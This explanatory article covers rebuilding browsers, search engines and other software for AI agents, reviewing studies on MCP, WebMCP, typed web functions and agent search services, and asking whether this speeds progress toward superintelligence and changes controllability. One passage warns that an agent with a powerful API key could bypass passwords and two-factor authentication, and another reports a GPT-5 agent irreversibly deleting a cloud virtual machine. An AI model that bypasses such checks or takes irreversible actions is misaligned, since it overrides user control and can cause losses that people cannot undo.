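# Rebuilding computing infrastructure for AI systems, and whether it shapes the path to superintelligence

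## What it means to rebuild computing for AI users

Rebuilding computing for AI users means changing browsers, search engines, operating systems and other shared software so that AI systems can work with them directly. Engineers designed most of this software for people, who read a screen and click. Since about 2025, some researchers and companies have argued that AI systems are a second class of user with different needs, and that the software should change to suit them. Some expect this change to affect how fast AI spreads and improves, and how well people can control it.

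### Agents, layers and interfaces

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and using tools. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket rather than just suggest a flight, as a chatbot might. Most current agents combine a large language model with a harness, the software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as becoming the web's "mid users", which do the navigating and processing for people, who remain the end users.

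A layer of computing infrastructure is shared software or hardware that other programs rely on, so their developers don't have to build the same functions again. An operating system, for example, lets a program save a file without handling the details of the disk. Browsers, search engines, databases and chips are also layers. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes the history of computing as a series of such platforms. The server and cloud eras each began with scattered experiments and settled on a common base for developers. The paper places agents at the scattered stage, with each team still writing its own harness. Redesigning a layer is powerful but slow because a change affects everything built on it.

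People and programs use a layer through its interfaces. A human-facing interface is the part of a service made for people to see and operate, such as a web page with buttons. An agent-facing interface is made for AI systems to read and operate, such as a list of callable functions with descriptions. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the "invocable capability", the smallest self-contained function that an agent can run reliably without a person's help. A written contract specifies the function's inputs, outputs, side effects and ways of failing, much of which a web page can leave for the reader to guess.

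Ordinary programs have long communicated through APIs (application programming interfaces), each a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. An API does not automatically suit an agent. *Agent-First Tool API*, a 2026 paper on business software, points out that conventional APIs are designed for callers that already know the exact parameters. An agent asked for "the downtown branch that opened last month" must first find the branch number. The paper adds that when a request fails, the agent needs a list of alternatives and possible corrections that it can act on by itself.

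Interface mismatch is the extra time, cost and errors an agent incurs because a layer was designed for people. It can arise, for example, when an agent books a flight.

### One flight, booked twice

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest refundable flight from London to Ibiza on 4 June.

On an ordinary travel site, the agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model a screenshot of the page, a text version of its structure, or both. The model picks one action, the browser carries it out, and the loop repeats with the changed page. To enter the date, the agent clicks a field, waits for a calendar, pages forward to June and clicks on the 4th. None of these clicks means "search for a flight". *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a button on Alaska Airlines' site that only opens the date-picker.

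Next the agent has to narrow the results to refundable fares, and filters are easy to get wrong. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a flight-search site where the "Departure airport" row contains the words "United States" and a narrow arrow. Clicking the words does nothing, because only the arrow opens the menu. A person would see this at once and try the arrow, but an agent needs another round of the loop to notice, and may not notice at all. In a small study for *ReUseIt* (2025), people who reviewed recordings of web agents found that some continued without applying all the filters the user had requested. An agent that skipped the refundable filter could buy our traveller a valid, well-priced ticket that can't be refunded.

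Calendars and time grids can prevent an agent from finishing a task. *ClawBench* (2026) includes traces from Doodle, a site for scheduling meetings. One agent typed in its times and finished by turn 38. Another, running the since superseded GPT-5.4, could not access the cells in the weekly grid, tried about a dozen scripted workarounds and gave up at turn 47. Jiang and colleagues estimate that booking travel can take tens of interactions and that work across several sites easily exceeds a hundred.

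If the agent can call functions, two calls and a short calculation can replace the calendar, the filter panel and the forms. webmcp.cool's *react flightsearch*, a directory entry for a demonstration by Google's Chrome Labs, describes a function called searchFlights, which takes three-letter codes for the origin and destination. The agent supplies LON and IBZ, and a system of this kind returns a list of offers as structured data. Duffel's *Displaying Offer and Order Conditions*, documentation from a company that sells access to airline bookings, shows a field in each offer called refund_before_departure, which holds a yes or no and, if Duffel knows it, the penalty. The agent discards every offer marked "no" and picks the cheapest of the rest. To book it, according to Duffel's *Orders*, the agent sends the offer's ID, payment details and a few facts about the passenger.

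An agent booking flights through Duffel still faces some uncertainty. Where the airline supplies no data, Duffel's refund field reads "null", which means unknown rather than "no". An offer can allow a refund but deduct £100, and the agent can't tell from the word "refundable" whether this traveller would accept that. Duffel also documents an expiry time for offers, so an agent that stops to ask the traveller may have to search again.

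The difference in steps comes from a difference in perception. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CI4A*, observe that web pages are designed for people, who see continuously and click quickly, so designers hide options until a click reveals them. An agent perceives a page in separate, slow rounds, so each extra click adds delay. They gave 23 kinds of page component, such as menus, tables and date-pickers, functions that an agent can call, and tested them on 182 tasks in a rebuilt set of practice websites. Choosing from a nested menu (province, then city, then district) fell from 4.2 steps to 1.1. The average task fell from 10.7 steps to 4.5, and the success rate was 86.3 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for the best competing agent. The competing agents differed in more than lacking the functions, so part of the gain may come from the agent's own design.

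The financial cost can also be high. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) note in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that the text version of a single page can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task that reads such a page at every step costs about $40. That is a bad case at 2025 prices, and many harnesses trim the page first, but the charge still grows with the number of steps.

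### Three responses to the mismatch

The most direct response is to leave the software alone and train agents to cope with it. *ScaleCUA* (2025) does this, gathering data across several platforms to train open-source agents that operate computers. The approach is attractive because an agent that could use any screen would need nobody's cooperation. But the mismatch affects even the training data. *ScaleCUA* reports that automation tools miss some elements a person would see, such as browser dialogs and certain drop-down lists, and that websites vary too much for collection programs to cover them fully.

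A service can instead keep its interface for people and add a second one for AI models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, lets a service describe its tools to a model, which can then call them. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page offer such tools to an agent in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that a site add a date-picking tool, because agents may not understand some fields designed for people. *LUMOS* (2026) proposes a similar interface for operating systems, which would draw on the machine-readable descriptions of windows and buttons that already exist for accessibility software.

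Outsiders can also add a second interface. Jiang and colleagues wrapped the Google Maps page in a function that takes two places and returns the distance, travel time and route, while a script does the clicking. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, generated commands for desktop programs from what was already installed on the machine. They tested one low-cost model on 368 tasks, and its success rate rose only from 68.5 percent with the programs' existing developer interfaces to 72.3 percent with the new commands. But the model used about 73 percent fewer tokens with the new commands, which saved a great deal of money.

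Wu and colleagues also found that agents benefit from ordinary software updates. They gave the same agents the same tasks in older and newer releases of six programs, again through the developer interfaces. Agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 pairings of model and program. In QGIS, a mapping program, one model's success rate rose from 33 to 65 percent. None of the releases were made for AI, but their clearer descriptions and operations closer to what users want still helped the agents. Designing for people and designing for agents are therefore less distinct than people often claim.

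The most radical response is to build separate systems for machines. *AgentOS* (2026) criticises the current practice of running agents as ordinary applications on operating systems designed for windows and typed commands. It proposes a system built around an "agent kernel" that interprets what the user wants, splits up the work and coordinates several agents, with today's applications reduced to modules. A person still gives the orders in this design, and few proposals exclude people entirely. *CrabOS* (2026) divides existing work environments into human-centred and AI-centred ones, then argues for one that humans and AI share. Wang and colleagues expect many systems to serve both, with screens kept for supervision, debugging and exceptions. Most of the redesign literature is therefore closer to proposing a second interface than machine-only software.

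### Who has argued for redesign

The best-known statement of the case is a talk that Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, gave on June 17, 2025, at AI Startup School, an event run by the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Wang (2025) wrote it up the same day in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. In the talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy, 2025), he described building an app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. The code worked on his laptop within hours, but logins, payments and deployment took another week. He spent nearly all of that week following documentation and clicking through web pages, and he asked why he was doing this himself.

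His answer was that digital information has a new kind of consumer. People use graphical interfaces and programs use APIs, but agents are programs that behave somewhat like people, and little has been built for them. He wanted sites to carry a plain-text file telling language models what the site is about. He praised companies that publish documentation in simple formatted text and replace the word "click" with a command an agent can run, and he was enthusiastic about MCP. He granted that agents could already click through interfaces, but this was still expensive and difficult, so he thought it worth "meeting LLMs halfway". Because a long tail of software would never adapt, he favoured both making software easier for agents to use and improving agents' ability to use existing interfaces. His argument weakens as models become cheaper and more capable. By April 2026, according to jc-aiwiki's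 *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a set of notes on a later interview, he was still complaining that most software and documentation were written for humans.

The academic version appeared the same month as the talk. Lù and colleagues, at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, argued that web pages serve users, APIs serve developers, and agents need a third interface. They offered six design principles and deliberately did not present a prototype. In July 2025 Yang and colleagues added the web's basic protocols, page format, indexing and search to the list of things to reconsider. The 2026 papers are more concrete. Qiu and colleagues published working components in January, and Jiang and colleagues published a scheme for typed web functions in February. In March, Wang and colleagues, several of them at the carmaker Geely, published general principles of software design.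 Proposals for APIs and operating systems followed between May and August. The computer scientist Jeff Dean has raised the related problem of tools that are too slow for the agents using them. Many of these texts are position papers or tests of the authors' own prototypes. Some authors work for companies with a stake in the result, including two of the six on the typed-functions paper, who are at Microsoft Research.

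### The argument in five premises

Engineers have mostly argued about cost and reliability. To get from there to the future of AI takes a longer argument, with five premises.

1. **Layers made for people cost AI systems time, money and errors.** The flight example illustrates the claim. How large the cost is, and in which layers, is a matter for measurement.
2. **Redesign removes that cost, and better models alone do not.** Jiang and colleagues hold that long chains of small actions breed errors however good the model. Simple arithmetic supports both sides. If each step goes right 99 percent of the time and no mistake can be repaired, a 50-step task succeeds 61 percent of the time and a 4-step task 96 percent. But raise the model's reliability to 99.9 percent per step, and the 50-step task succeeds 95 percent of the time with no redesign at all.
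3. **Enough owners of services will redesign.** A second interface needs upkeep, and a site that lives on advertising may prefer human visitors. Jiang and colleagues reply that outsiders can start by wrapping existing pages, and that owners will follow once agents bring them business.
4. **Removing the cost speeds diffusion, and perhaps the growth of capability.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use across the economy. The venture capital firm Sequoia, in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), urges founders to exploit a "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what companies have put to use. The further claim is that agents doing AI research would work faster on better tools and so bring superintelligence nearer, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.
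5. **Redesigned layers change controllability**, that is, how far people can identify, authorise, limit, stop and trace an AI system. A record of named function calls is easier to audit than a trail of clicks. The premise leaves open whether control improves on balance.

The premise about speed depends on the three before it. If existing interfaces hinder AI systems only slightly, if better models overcome the hindrance, or if few owners rebuild, redesign will do little to speed progress toward superintelligence. The premise about control requires only that owners rebuild, because a new interface changes who can do what and what record remains, even if it saves no time.

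An agent's speed and people's control over it do not always go together. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a powerful API key can call a site's internal functions directly, bypassing password prompts and two-factor authentication. Such an agent would be fast but poorly controlled. In Chrome's WebMCP documentation, *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) gives a sample function called book_flight, with a flag that marks the action as consequential so that the browser can require the traveller's confirmation before any payment. This slows the booking but keeps a person in charge of it. However, the site has to set the flag itself, and the default is "false".

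## Web pages and browsers

Browsers are good for measuring interface mismatch because every page already exists in several forms, and a harness can send any of them to the model.

### How an agent reads a page

A browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model) and draws the visible ones on the screen. It also derives a shorter accessibility tree, which gives the role, name and state of each important element, such as "button, Search, disabled". Screen readers for blind people rely on this tree. An AI agent can work from a screenshot, the DOM or the accessibility tree.

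*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. In the HTML, one link is a line of code with a tag, an address and an identifying number. In the accessibility tree, it is number 7, a link named HomePage, marked as clickable and visible. An agent that reads either text can answer "click 7", but one that sees only the screenshot has to give the link's position in pixels. *WebFovea* (2026) deals with a failure specific to clicking by position, in which the model chooses the right button but the click lands somewhere else.

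A screenshot preserves the layout, colours and sizes that designers use to guide people. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's site for web developers, gives the example of a big Delete button, which an agent will probably treat with more caution than a small Help link. But a screenshot leaves out whatever the page hides, such as the options in a closed menu. The guide says screenshots are slow and use many tokens, whereas Lù and colleagues call them token-efficient. They can both be right, because an image takes about the same number of tokens however complicated the page is. That is fewer than the full code of a large page takes, but more than a short accessibility tree does.

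The DOM includes hidden menu options and shows which elements belong together, so an agent can tell which product a "Buy now" button refers to. It is also full of material that only affects appearance, so a single page can exceed a million tokens. The DOM can also mislead an agent, because developers sometimes use styling and a script to make a generic box look and work like a button, while the code still describes it as a box.

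The accessibility tree leaves out most of a web page's bulk. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested shopping agents that read accessibility trees. The agents used about 241,000 tokens per task over an average of 23 steps, or roughly 10,000 tokens a step.

Both text forms depend on how the developer wrote the page. In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, Gao (2026) gave agents the same tasks on 60 page components, built in plain HTML and with eight common component libraries. Agents succeeded 91 percent of the time with plain HTML and between 68 and 87 percent with the libraries, although the tasks looked equivalent to a person. Failures mostly involved choices that appear only after a click, controls whose state is hard to determine from the code, and results that leave little trace.

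*WebPageBench* (2026) tested one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 152 tasks. The model completed 74 to 76 percent of them with harnesses that read the DOM and 48 percent with screenshots. Training probably accounts for part of the gap, since Fara-1.5-9B, a model a third of the size, completed 64 percent with screenshots, although Fara failed to report nearly a quarter of its successes.

Screenshots can help an agent even when it already has the page's text. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removed screenshots from a GPT-5 agent that had been receiving both text and screenshots. The agent's success rate fell from 52 to 46 percent on a shop's administration site and from 47 to 38 percent on a discussion forum. But Steiner and colleagues left screenshots out because including them had lowered scores in earlier tests on the same shops.

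### The Agentic Web Interface

Lù and colleagues proposed an interface for agents called an Agentic Web Interface (AWI). They thought existing APIs could not fill this role, because an API usually offers fewer actions than the page and rarely handles things like sorting the list on the screen. Web pages are also unreliable for agents, because a site can rewrite its code without changing its appearance, which gives an agent completely different input. Agents' repeated page loads can slow a site down for people, and owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. As agents get better at the puzzles, owners make them harder, and some people can no longer solve them.

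The paper sets out six principles for an AWI:

1. It should be standardised, with the same actions on every site. Under MCP, a function that fetches a file may need an owner and a repository name on GitHub but a project number on GitLab.
2. It should be human-centric. A person should be able to pause the agent and change the task midway.
3. It should be safe, with access rules written for agents. An agent could pay through a password manager without seeing the card number, and would need the user's confirmation before deleting an account.
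4. It should use optimal representations, meaning that it sends what the task requires and nothing else. An agent could ask for small versions of the photographs in a gallery, for example.
5. It should be efficient to host. A site could limit how many agents use it at once and make the rest queue, so that people's pages stay fast.
6. It should be developer-friendly, because the site's own developers will have to build and maintain it.

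Some of these goals conflict. Having the same actions on every site would suit agents, but the developer of an unusual site will want unusual functions. To send only what a task requires, a site must be able to foresee the task. Lù and colleagues had no prototype to measure, and they expected researchers, developers and users to work out the details together.

They also explained why MCP alone would not be enough. If an agent has fetched a list of white shoes through MCP and wants it sorted by price, it has to request the whole list again, whereas an AWI would keep the list and sort it. WebMCP comes closer, because its functions run inside an open page that keeps track of what it is showing. But WebMCP lets each site choose its own function names and inputs, so it does not meet the first principle.

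### One WebMCP exchange

Suppose the traveller's agent has found a flight to Ibiza and the booking page supports WebMCP. Chrome's documentation, by Klepper and Beaufort, describes what happens next.

To begin the exchange, a script on the page registers a function with the browser, supplying a name (book_flight), a description in ordinary English, a schema and the code to run. The schema lists the inputs and their types. The two inputs here, both required, are the flight's ID, as text, and the number of passengers.

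The agent's software then requests a list of the available functions from the browser, with their names, descriptions, inputs and sites of origin. By default, the list includes only functions from the page's own site. If the page embeds a hotel partner's page, the partner's functions appear only if the partner has exposed them to the booking site and the software has included the partner's address in its request.

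The model reads the list, picks book_flight and supplies the flight's ID and the number 1. Because the site has flagged the function as consequential, the browser can stop and ask the traveller to confirm. If the traveller agrees, the site's code runs inside the open page, using the existing login. The code returns a line of text saying that it has booked one passenger on the flight, and the model decides what to do next. The traveller or the agent can cancel while the code is running.

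The model can do all of this without a picture or the DOM. However, it has to rely on the description, since nothing in the exchange proves that book_flight does only what is described.

Confirmation is the least settled step because it depends on a flag that the site may not have set. An earlier draft of the specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, also lets the site's code pause midway to question the user, but has only the word "TODO" where it should define how this works. It also has only "TODO" for a simpler version of WebMCP for ordinary forms. According to technical notes from a W3C Community Group, this version would let a site define standard actions in a form's HTML and keep scripts for complicated ones.

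WebMCP is a joint effort of Microsoft and Google (Brosset, 2026, *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*). The WebMCP draft is not a standard of the W3C, the main standards body for the web, and is not on its standards track. Chrome offers WebMCP as an origin trial, which lets sites experiment with it on live pages.

### MCP, llms.txt, MCP Apps and Cloudflare's scheme

Unlike WebMCP, MCP does not need an open page. An MCP server usually runs on the service's own machines, so an agent can call it from a chat app or a command line without a browser. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary APIs have documentation but no standard way of delivering it to a model. MCP delivers the documentation with each function, so a model can learn to use the function on the spot.

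An llms.txt file, the kind of plain-text guide Karpathy wanted sites to have, helps an agent read a site but does not let it do anything there. *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* (Salkever, 2026) describes how the payments company Adyen came to use one. AI bots made 11.6 percent of more than 10 million requests to its documentation site, and most of the generative-AI traffic came from assistants helping programmers. Adyen added an llms.txt file, versions of its pages in Markdown (a simple text format) and a downloadable copy of all the documentation. Salkever gives no figures on whether the assistants' answers improved.

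WebMCP lets an agent operate a website, while MCP Apps let a service send a small interactive interface to the agent's window. A person might use it to compare three flights on a chart or choose a seat, which is easier to do by eye than in a conversation.

In *Building an open Agentic Internet* (August 2026), Galilee, Papper and Galloni set out a wider scheme from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between many websites and their visitors. They argue that the web should become readable, discoverable, callable and payable. "Readable" means serving pages as Markdown, which saves tokens. "Discoverable" means giving agents a search interface and telling site owners how visible their sites are to agents. "Callable" means letting agents call a site's functions, through WebMCP or a Cloudflare product that lets them write code to do so. "Payable" means that an agent can pay a site for each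 request. The scheme's main additions to the mechanisms above are discovery and payment. Agents need discovery because they cannot call a function they don't know about, and sites need payment because agents never see the ads that fund many of them. Cloudflare sells products for all four parts, and the article reports no tests of whether agents complete more tasks with them.

*Browser for Agent to Access Web Context* (Zhao, 2025), a presentation from Microsoft's Edge browser team, similarly recommends using screenshots and simulated clicks only as a fallback, because they are slow, expensive and unpredictable.

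### Same model, different interface

The best evidence for such recommendations comes from experiments that give one model the same tasks through different interfaces. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this on WebArena, a set of practice websites that includes a shop, a forum, a map and a site for storing code. The model completed 14.8 percent of tasks by browsing alone, 29.2 percent with APIs alone, and 38.9 percent when it could use both. One task asked how many changes a user had made to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through the project's history until it ran out of steps, then answered zero. The API agent found the answer with three lines of code. These gains depended on good APIs. The code site offered 988 API functions, but the forum had only 31 and no documentation, so the researchers had to supply some of what was missing.

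Four later studies used stronger models:

- Steiner and colleagues built four electronics shops and had agents search, compare and buy.
- Esfandiarpoor and colleagues simulated a software company. They gave agents either a text-based browser or a search tool for finding the right function among more than 18,000.
- Lou and colleagues returned to WebArena and added the sites' APIs to a browsing agent.
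- Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested three business programs. Agents used a browser, freely available MCP servers, or a command line from which they could write their own API requests.

The table gives the share of tasks completed and, where available, the average cost per task.

| Tasks | Model | Web pages only | With functions |
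|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in online shops | average of four models | 57%, $0.52 | MCP: 62%, $0.27 |
| 175 in a software company | GPT-5 | 40.0%, $2.20 | MCP: 42.3%, $0.85 |
| 764 on WebArena | GPT-5 | 36.5% | APIs plus browsing: 49.9% |
| 729 in business software | GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | MCP: 38.8%, $0.23; command line: 73.5%, $0.19 |

Functions cut the cost by roughly half or more wherever the table gives a price. Their effect on success ranges from a gain of 13 points to a loss of almost 35.

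The loss comes from missing functions. When Bechard and colleagues asked for an iPad Pro, the MCP agent found it in the catalogue but had no function for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The MCP server for that program, ServiceNow, offered 83 narrow functions, and GPT-5.4 completed 18.5 percent of the tasks. The server for another program, ERPNext, offered only seven, but they worked on every type of record, and the same model completed 62.8 percent. Bechard and colleagues blame the sets of functions they tested, not MCP itself. Most of these researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three programs.

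They used the servers unmodified to imitate ordinary practice. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues filled gaps by hand and checked that every task was possible with the functions provided. This difference in method probably explains much of why they reached different verdicts on MCP.

A complete set of functions doesn't help an agent much if it can't find the right one. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when searching through the 18,000 functions (22.9 percent) than when browsing (24.6 percent). When given the right functions for each task, it reached 38.9 percent. GPT-5 gained only about two points from the same help, because it was already good at searching.

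Some of the improvement in the shopping study came from better search, because the MCP agents queried an index that matches products by meaning, while the page-reading agents used each shop's ordinary search box. On the 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out, GPT-4.1 did better with web pages, completing every task compared with 73 percent through MCP. MCP's advantage in time was larger and more consistent, with the average falling from 291 seconds per task to 62.

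Results also depend on who writes the functions. The sites' own APIs helped all five models that Lou and colleagues tested, but increased token use, partly because the agent had to look through hundreds of functions. Functions that a model had written from its own browsing mainly helped weaker models. A set written by GPT-5-mini raised GPT-5-nano's score on WebArena from 24.4 to 28.6 percent but lowered GPT-5's from 52.9 to 50.9 percent. GPT-5's 52.9 percent, achieved in a harness with no special functions, is higher than the 49.9 percent it achieved with APIs in a different harness on nearly the same tasks. Improving the harness can therefore help as much as improving the interface.

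*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) supports this with a comparison on a single software task. Two harnesses without MCP support cost 5 to 28 times less than five widely used ones, while the cost comparison between MCP and the command line was inconclusive. Only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP functions exclusively, so an agent may ignore the interface a tester assigns it. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave MCP and the command line equivalent abilities and found the better choice depended on the setting. The model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 through MCP and 56.7 through the command line in ALFWorld, a simulated household, but 64.4 through MCP and 59.5 through the command line in WebShop, a simulated shop.

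### Repairing the shared page

Gao's design system, Affora, improves the existing page instead of adding a second interface. Gao distinguishes what a page shows people from what its code declares. Affora's rules require the code to declare every control, choice and result, and to keep those declarations when the screen changes. Designers can still choose colours, shapes and layout.

On pages made for the test, agents completed 46 of 60 attempts before the changes and all 60 after them. Adding standard accessibility labels made no difference, with 45 successes. But adding a separate text file explaining the page also led to 60 successes, and writing one would usually be much less work than rebuilding the components. With WebMCP-style functions, agents completed all 55 attempts on a different set of actions, but Gao warns that this is not a matched comparison.

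Results on other people's software were mixed. In one administration program, success at finding items behind unhelpful labels rose from 23 to 64 percent, but success with items already in view changed little. In WebShop, the published rules made no difference, with 9 successes in 117 attempts before and after, because they did not cover the site's type of hidden button. Gao then wrote a rule for it, and successes rose to 80. This shows that the diagnosis was right, but not that Affora works on unfamiliar sites, because the rule was written after seeing the failure. In a longer task, publishing a software release, Affora reduced token use by 24 to 41 percent, based on only one or two successful pairs of runs per condition.

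Gao lists further limits. The models were small or mid-sized, most tasks were short, and the outside sites were mainly shops and administration programs. The study included no human users, so it cannot show that the changed pages are as good for people.

### What the comparisons leave open

The researchers chose the tasks and sites in all of these studies, and that choice can determine the result. In the shopping study, MCP did far better than web pages when the request named an exact product, but slightly worse when the request was vague, such as one for a keyboard suited to remote work. An average over both kinds of task depends on how many of each the researchers included. Nobody has shown that the mix of tasks in these studies resembles what people ask agents to do.

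Practice sites are also easier for agents to use than the open web because they don't block automated visitors or suddenly change their layout. This should bias the results towards browsing. But researchers tend to pick software with good APIs, which biases the results towards functions. The studies give no way to tell which bias is larger.

Success rates also miss some kinds of harm. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine while using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and could not undo the deletion. They add that their 17 Azure tasks cover only a small part of the service. None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less help from the interface.

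### A second interface or a separate network

With WebMCP, MCP and Affora, people and agents use the same service. Pilot Protocol, founded by Artemii Amelin, instead gives agents their own network. In *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own*, Beyatte (2026) describes it as an open-source networking layer and reports that 250,000 agents had connected before its public launch. That figure does not measure how many useful services those agents can reach or how many tasks they complete.

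A separate network could drop page formats and other conventions that exist for human readers. But a networking layer only carries messages, so a shop that joined would still have to describe its functions, check who was calling and keep its stock and prices consistent with its website. A second interface on an existing site can share the site's accounts, stock records and rules. A person can also open the ordinary page and see what the agent ordered, whereas on a separate network someone would have to build that view. Gao suggests that agents act through functions and that the service show the important results on a page people can inspect.

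## Search engines and databases

An agent usually has to find a page before it can read or operate it. Agents differ from the intended users of both search engines and databases. Engineers designed search engines for people typing a few words, and databases mostly for programs whose developers already knew what the tables contained.

### Search for people

A search engine copies pages from the web and builds an index of which pages contain each word. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the matching pages and shows about ten links, each with a short extract called a snippet. People choose a link by its snippet, and their clicks help the engine improve its ranking. Advertisers pay for places beside the links.

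Search engines suit short visits. Human search sessions average 1.7 queries, and 77.6 percent consist of a single query, according to earlier research cited in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026). *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) notes that people's queries also tend to be short, ambiguous and mistyped. Engines therefore gain a lot by correcting and expanding them.

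Ning and colleagues analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. The agents averaged about 3.6 queries per session and usually sent the next one within a minute. They tended to write full questions with several conditions. Of their follow-up queries, 32 percent nearly repeated the previous one, and the results of those pairs overlapped by 78 percent. The logs don't record whether an agent found its answer, so a repeated query could mean the agent was stuck or was checking something.

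Several features of ordinary search lose their value when the user is an AI agent. Agents seldom need help with spelling or phrasing. They receive results through an API, so the engine gets no clicks to show which results were useful. They don't look at ads, so the provider has to charge for each request. Snippets also serve a different purpose, because a model may answer from one without opening the page. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test on recent news, found that agents made more searches than page visits, which suggests that they often rely on snippets.

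The limit of ten links matters less than one might expect. DeepResearchGym could return up to 100 documents per query, but Ning and colleagues found that 92 percent of sessions stuck to 1, 5 or 10. Many harnesses seem to hard-code the number, which a better search engine can't change.

### Search for models

Exa, which launched in 2022 under the name Metaphor, builds its own index for AI systems. Its founders argue that these systems send more and longer queries than people do, and gain nothing from a ranking shaped by clicks. The engine compares the embedding of a query with those of the documents. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Exa's chief executive, Will Bryk, gave the example of a search for shirts without stripes. An engine that only matches words could easily return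 striped shirts, but Bryk said that Exa's could answer the query after a year and a half of work.

Parallel Web Systems asks agents to state an objective instead of guessing at keywords. It says it ranks pages by their relevance to that objective and returns compressed extracts, so one request can replace several. It also claims that this improves accuracy and lowers cost. Parallel lists three levels of service. The fastest takes about 0.7 seconds and costs $1 per thousand requests. The other two cost $5 per thousand. One returns longer extracts in about one second, and the other does research in several steps in about three seconds.

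Other companies concentrate on search volume. According to Zhang (2026), in *本周AI项目推荐* ("AI projects of the week"), Octen's founders criticise existing search APIs for keeping the human pattern of one query and one response. Octen splits a complex question into many smaller ones, runs dozens or hundreds of searches at once and merges the results. It claims a median response time of 62 milliseconds. Zhang points out that these figures come mainly from Octen's own benchmark and that not every agent needs so many simultaneous searches. Response time matters when each search depends on the last. Twenty consecutive searches take a minute at three seconds each, but little more than a second at Octen's claimed speed.

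Cloudflare's Web Search API, released as a beta in October 2026, has no index of its own. It passes each request to the developer's choice of Exa, Linkup or Ceramic.ai and returns the results as structured data. Cloudflare's *Changelog* says that all three providers support zero data retention for these requests and have committed to Cloudflare's rules for well-behaved crawlers. Cloudflare charges the providers' list prices. It makes no claim about accuracy in the announcement, so the service's main attraction is that developers can switch providers without rewriting much code. Ceramic also offers to pay site owners when their content appears in its results, according to Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter*.

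### Same model, different search tool

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with different search tools, using 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. It compared BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the query words they contain, with an index based on embeddings. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9 percent with BM25 to 70.1 percent with embeddings, while its searches per question fell from 23.2 to 21.7. The older GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.6 to 35.4 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5 percent when given all the relevant documents, so finding the evidence was a much bigger obstacle for it than reasoning about it.

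Commercial services differ less in accuracy. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave a GPT-5.4 agent 100 difficult questions with search from Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl. Brave also runs a public search engine, while Tavily and Firecrawl sell mainly to AI developers. The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. With so few questions, the true difference between two services could be as large as nine or ten percentage points. The study did not include Exa or Parallel, so it does not test Parallel's claim of higher accuracy.

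The services scored similarly but returned different evidence. Brave's results contained enough information to answer 30 of the questions before the agent opened any page, compared with 16 for each of the others, though Brave also sent more text. For 44 questions, at least one of the three runs gave a correct answer, so choosing the right service for each question could help a great deal. Some of that gain might also come from running the same service three times.

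*Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) also gives prices. It compares the search that providers build into five models with two outside services, BrightData and Serper. The table shows average accuracy over the five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change.

| Search tool | SimpleQA | FreshQA | Search cost per 1,000 queries |
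|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.4% | $0 |
| Built-in | 87.7% | 72.6% | $20.00 |
| BrightData | 86.1% | 68.0% | about $1.80 |
| Serper | 83.3% | 67.3% | about $0.67 |

Having any search tool mattered much more than having the best one. Serper, which gives programs access to Google's results, came within about five points of the built-in tools at a thirtieth of the price, even though Google's engine was made for people. The built-in tool isn't always the better choice. In *LiveNewsBench*, switching from a common search setup to the developer's built-in tool raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 42 percent.

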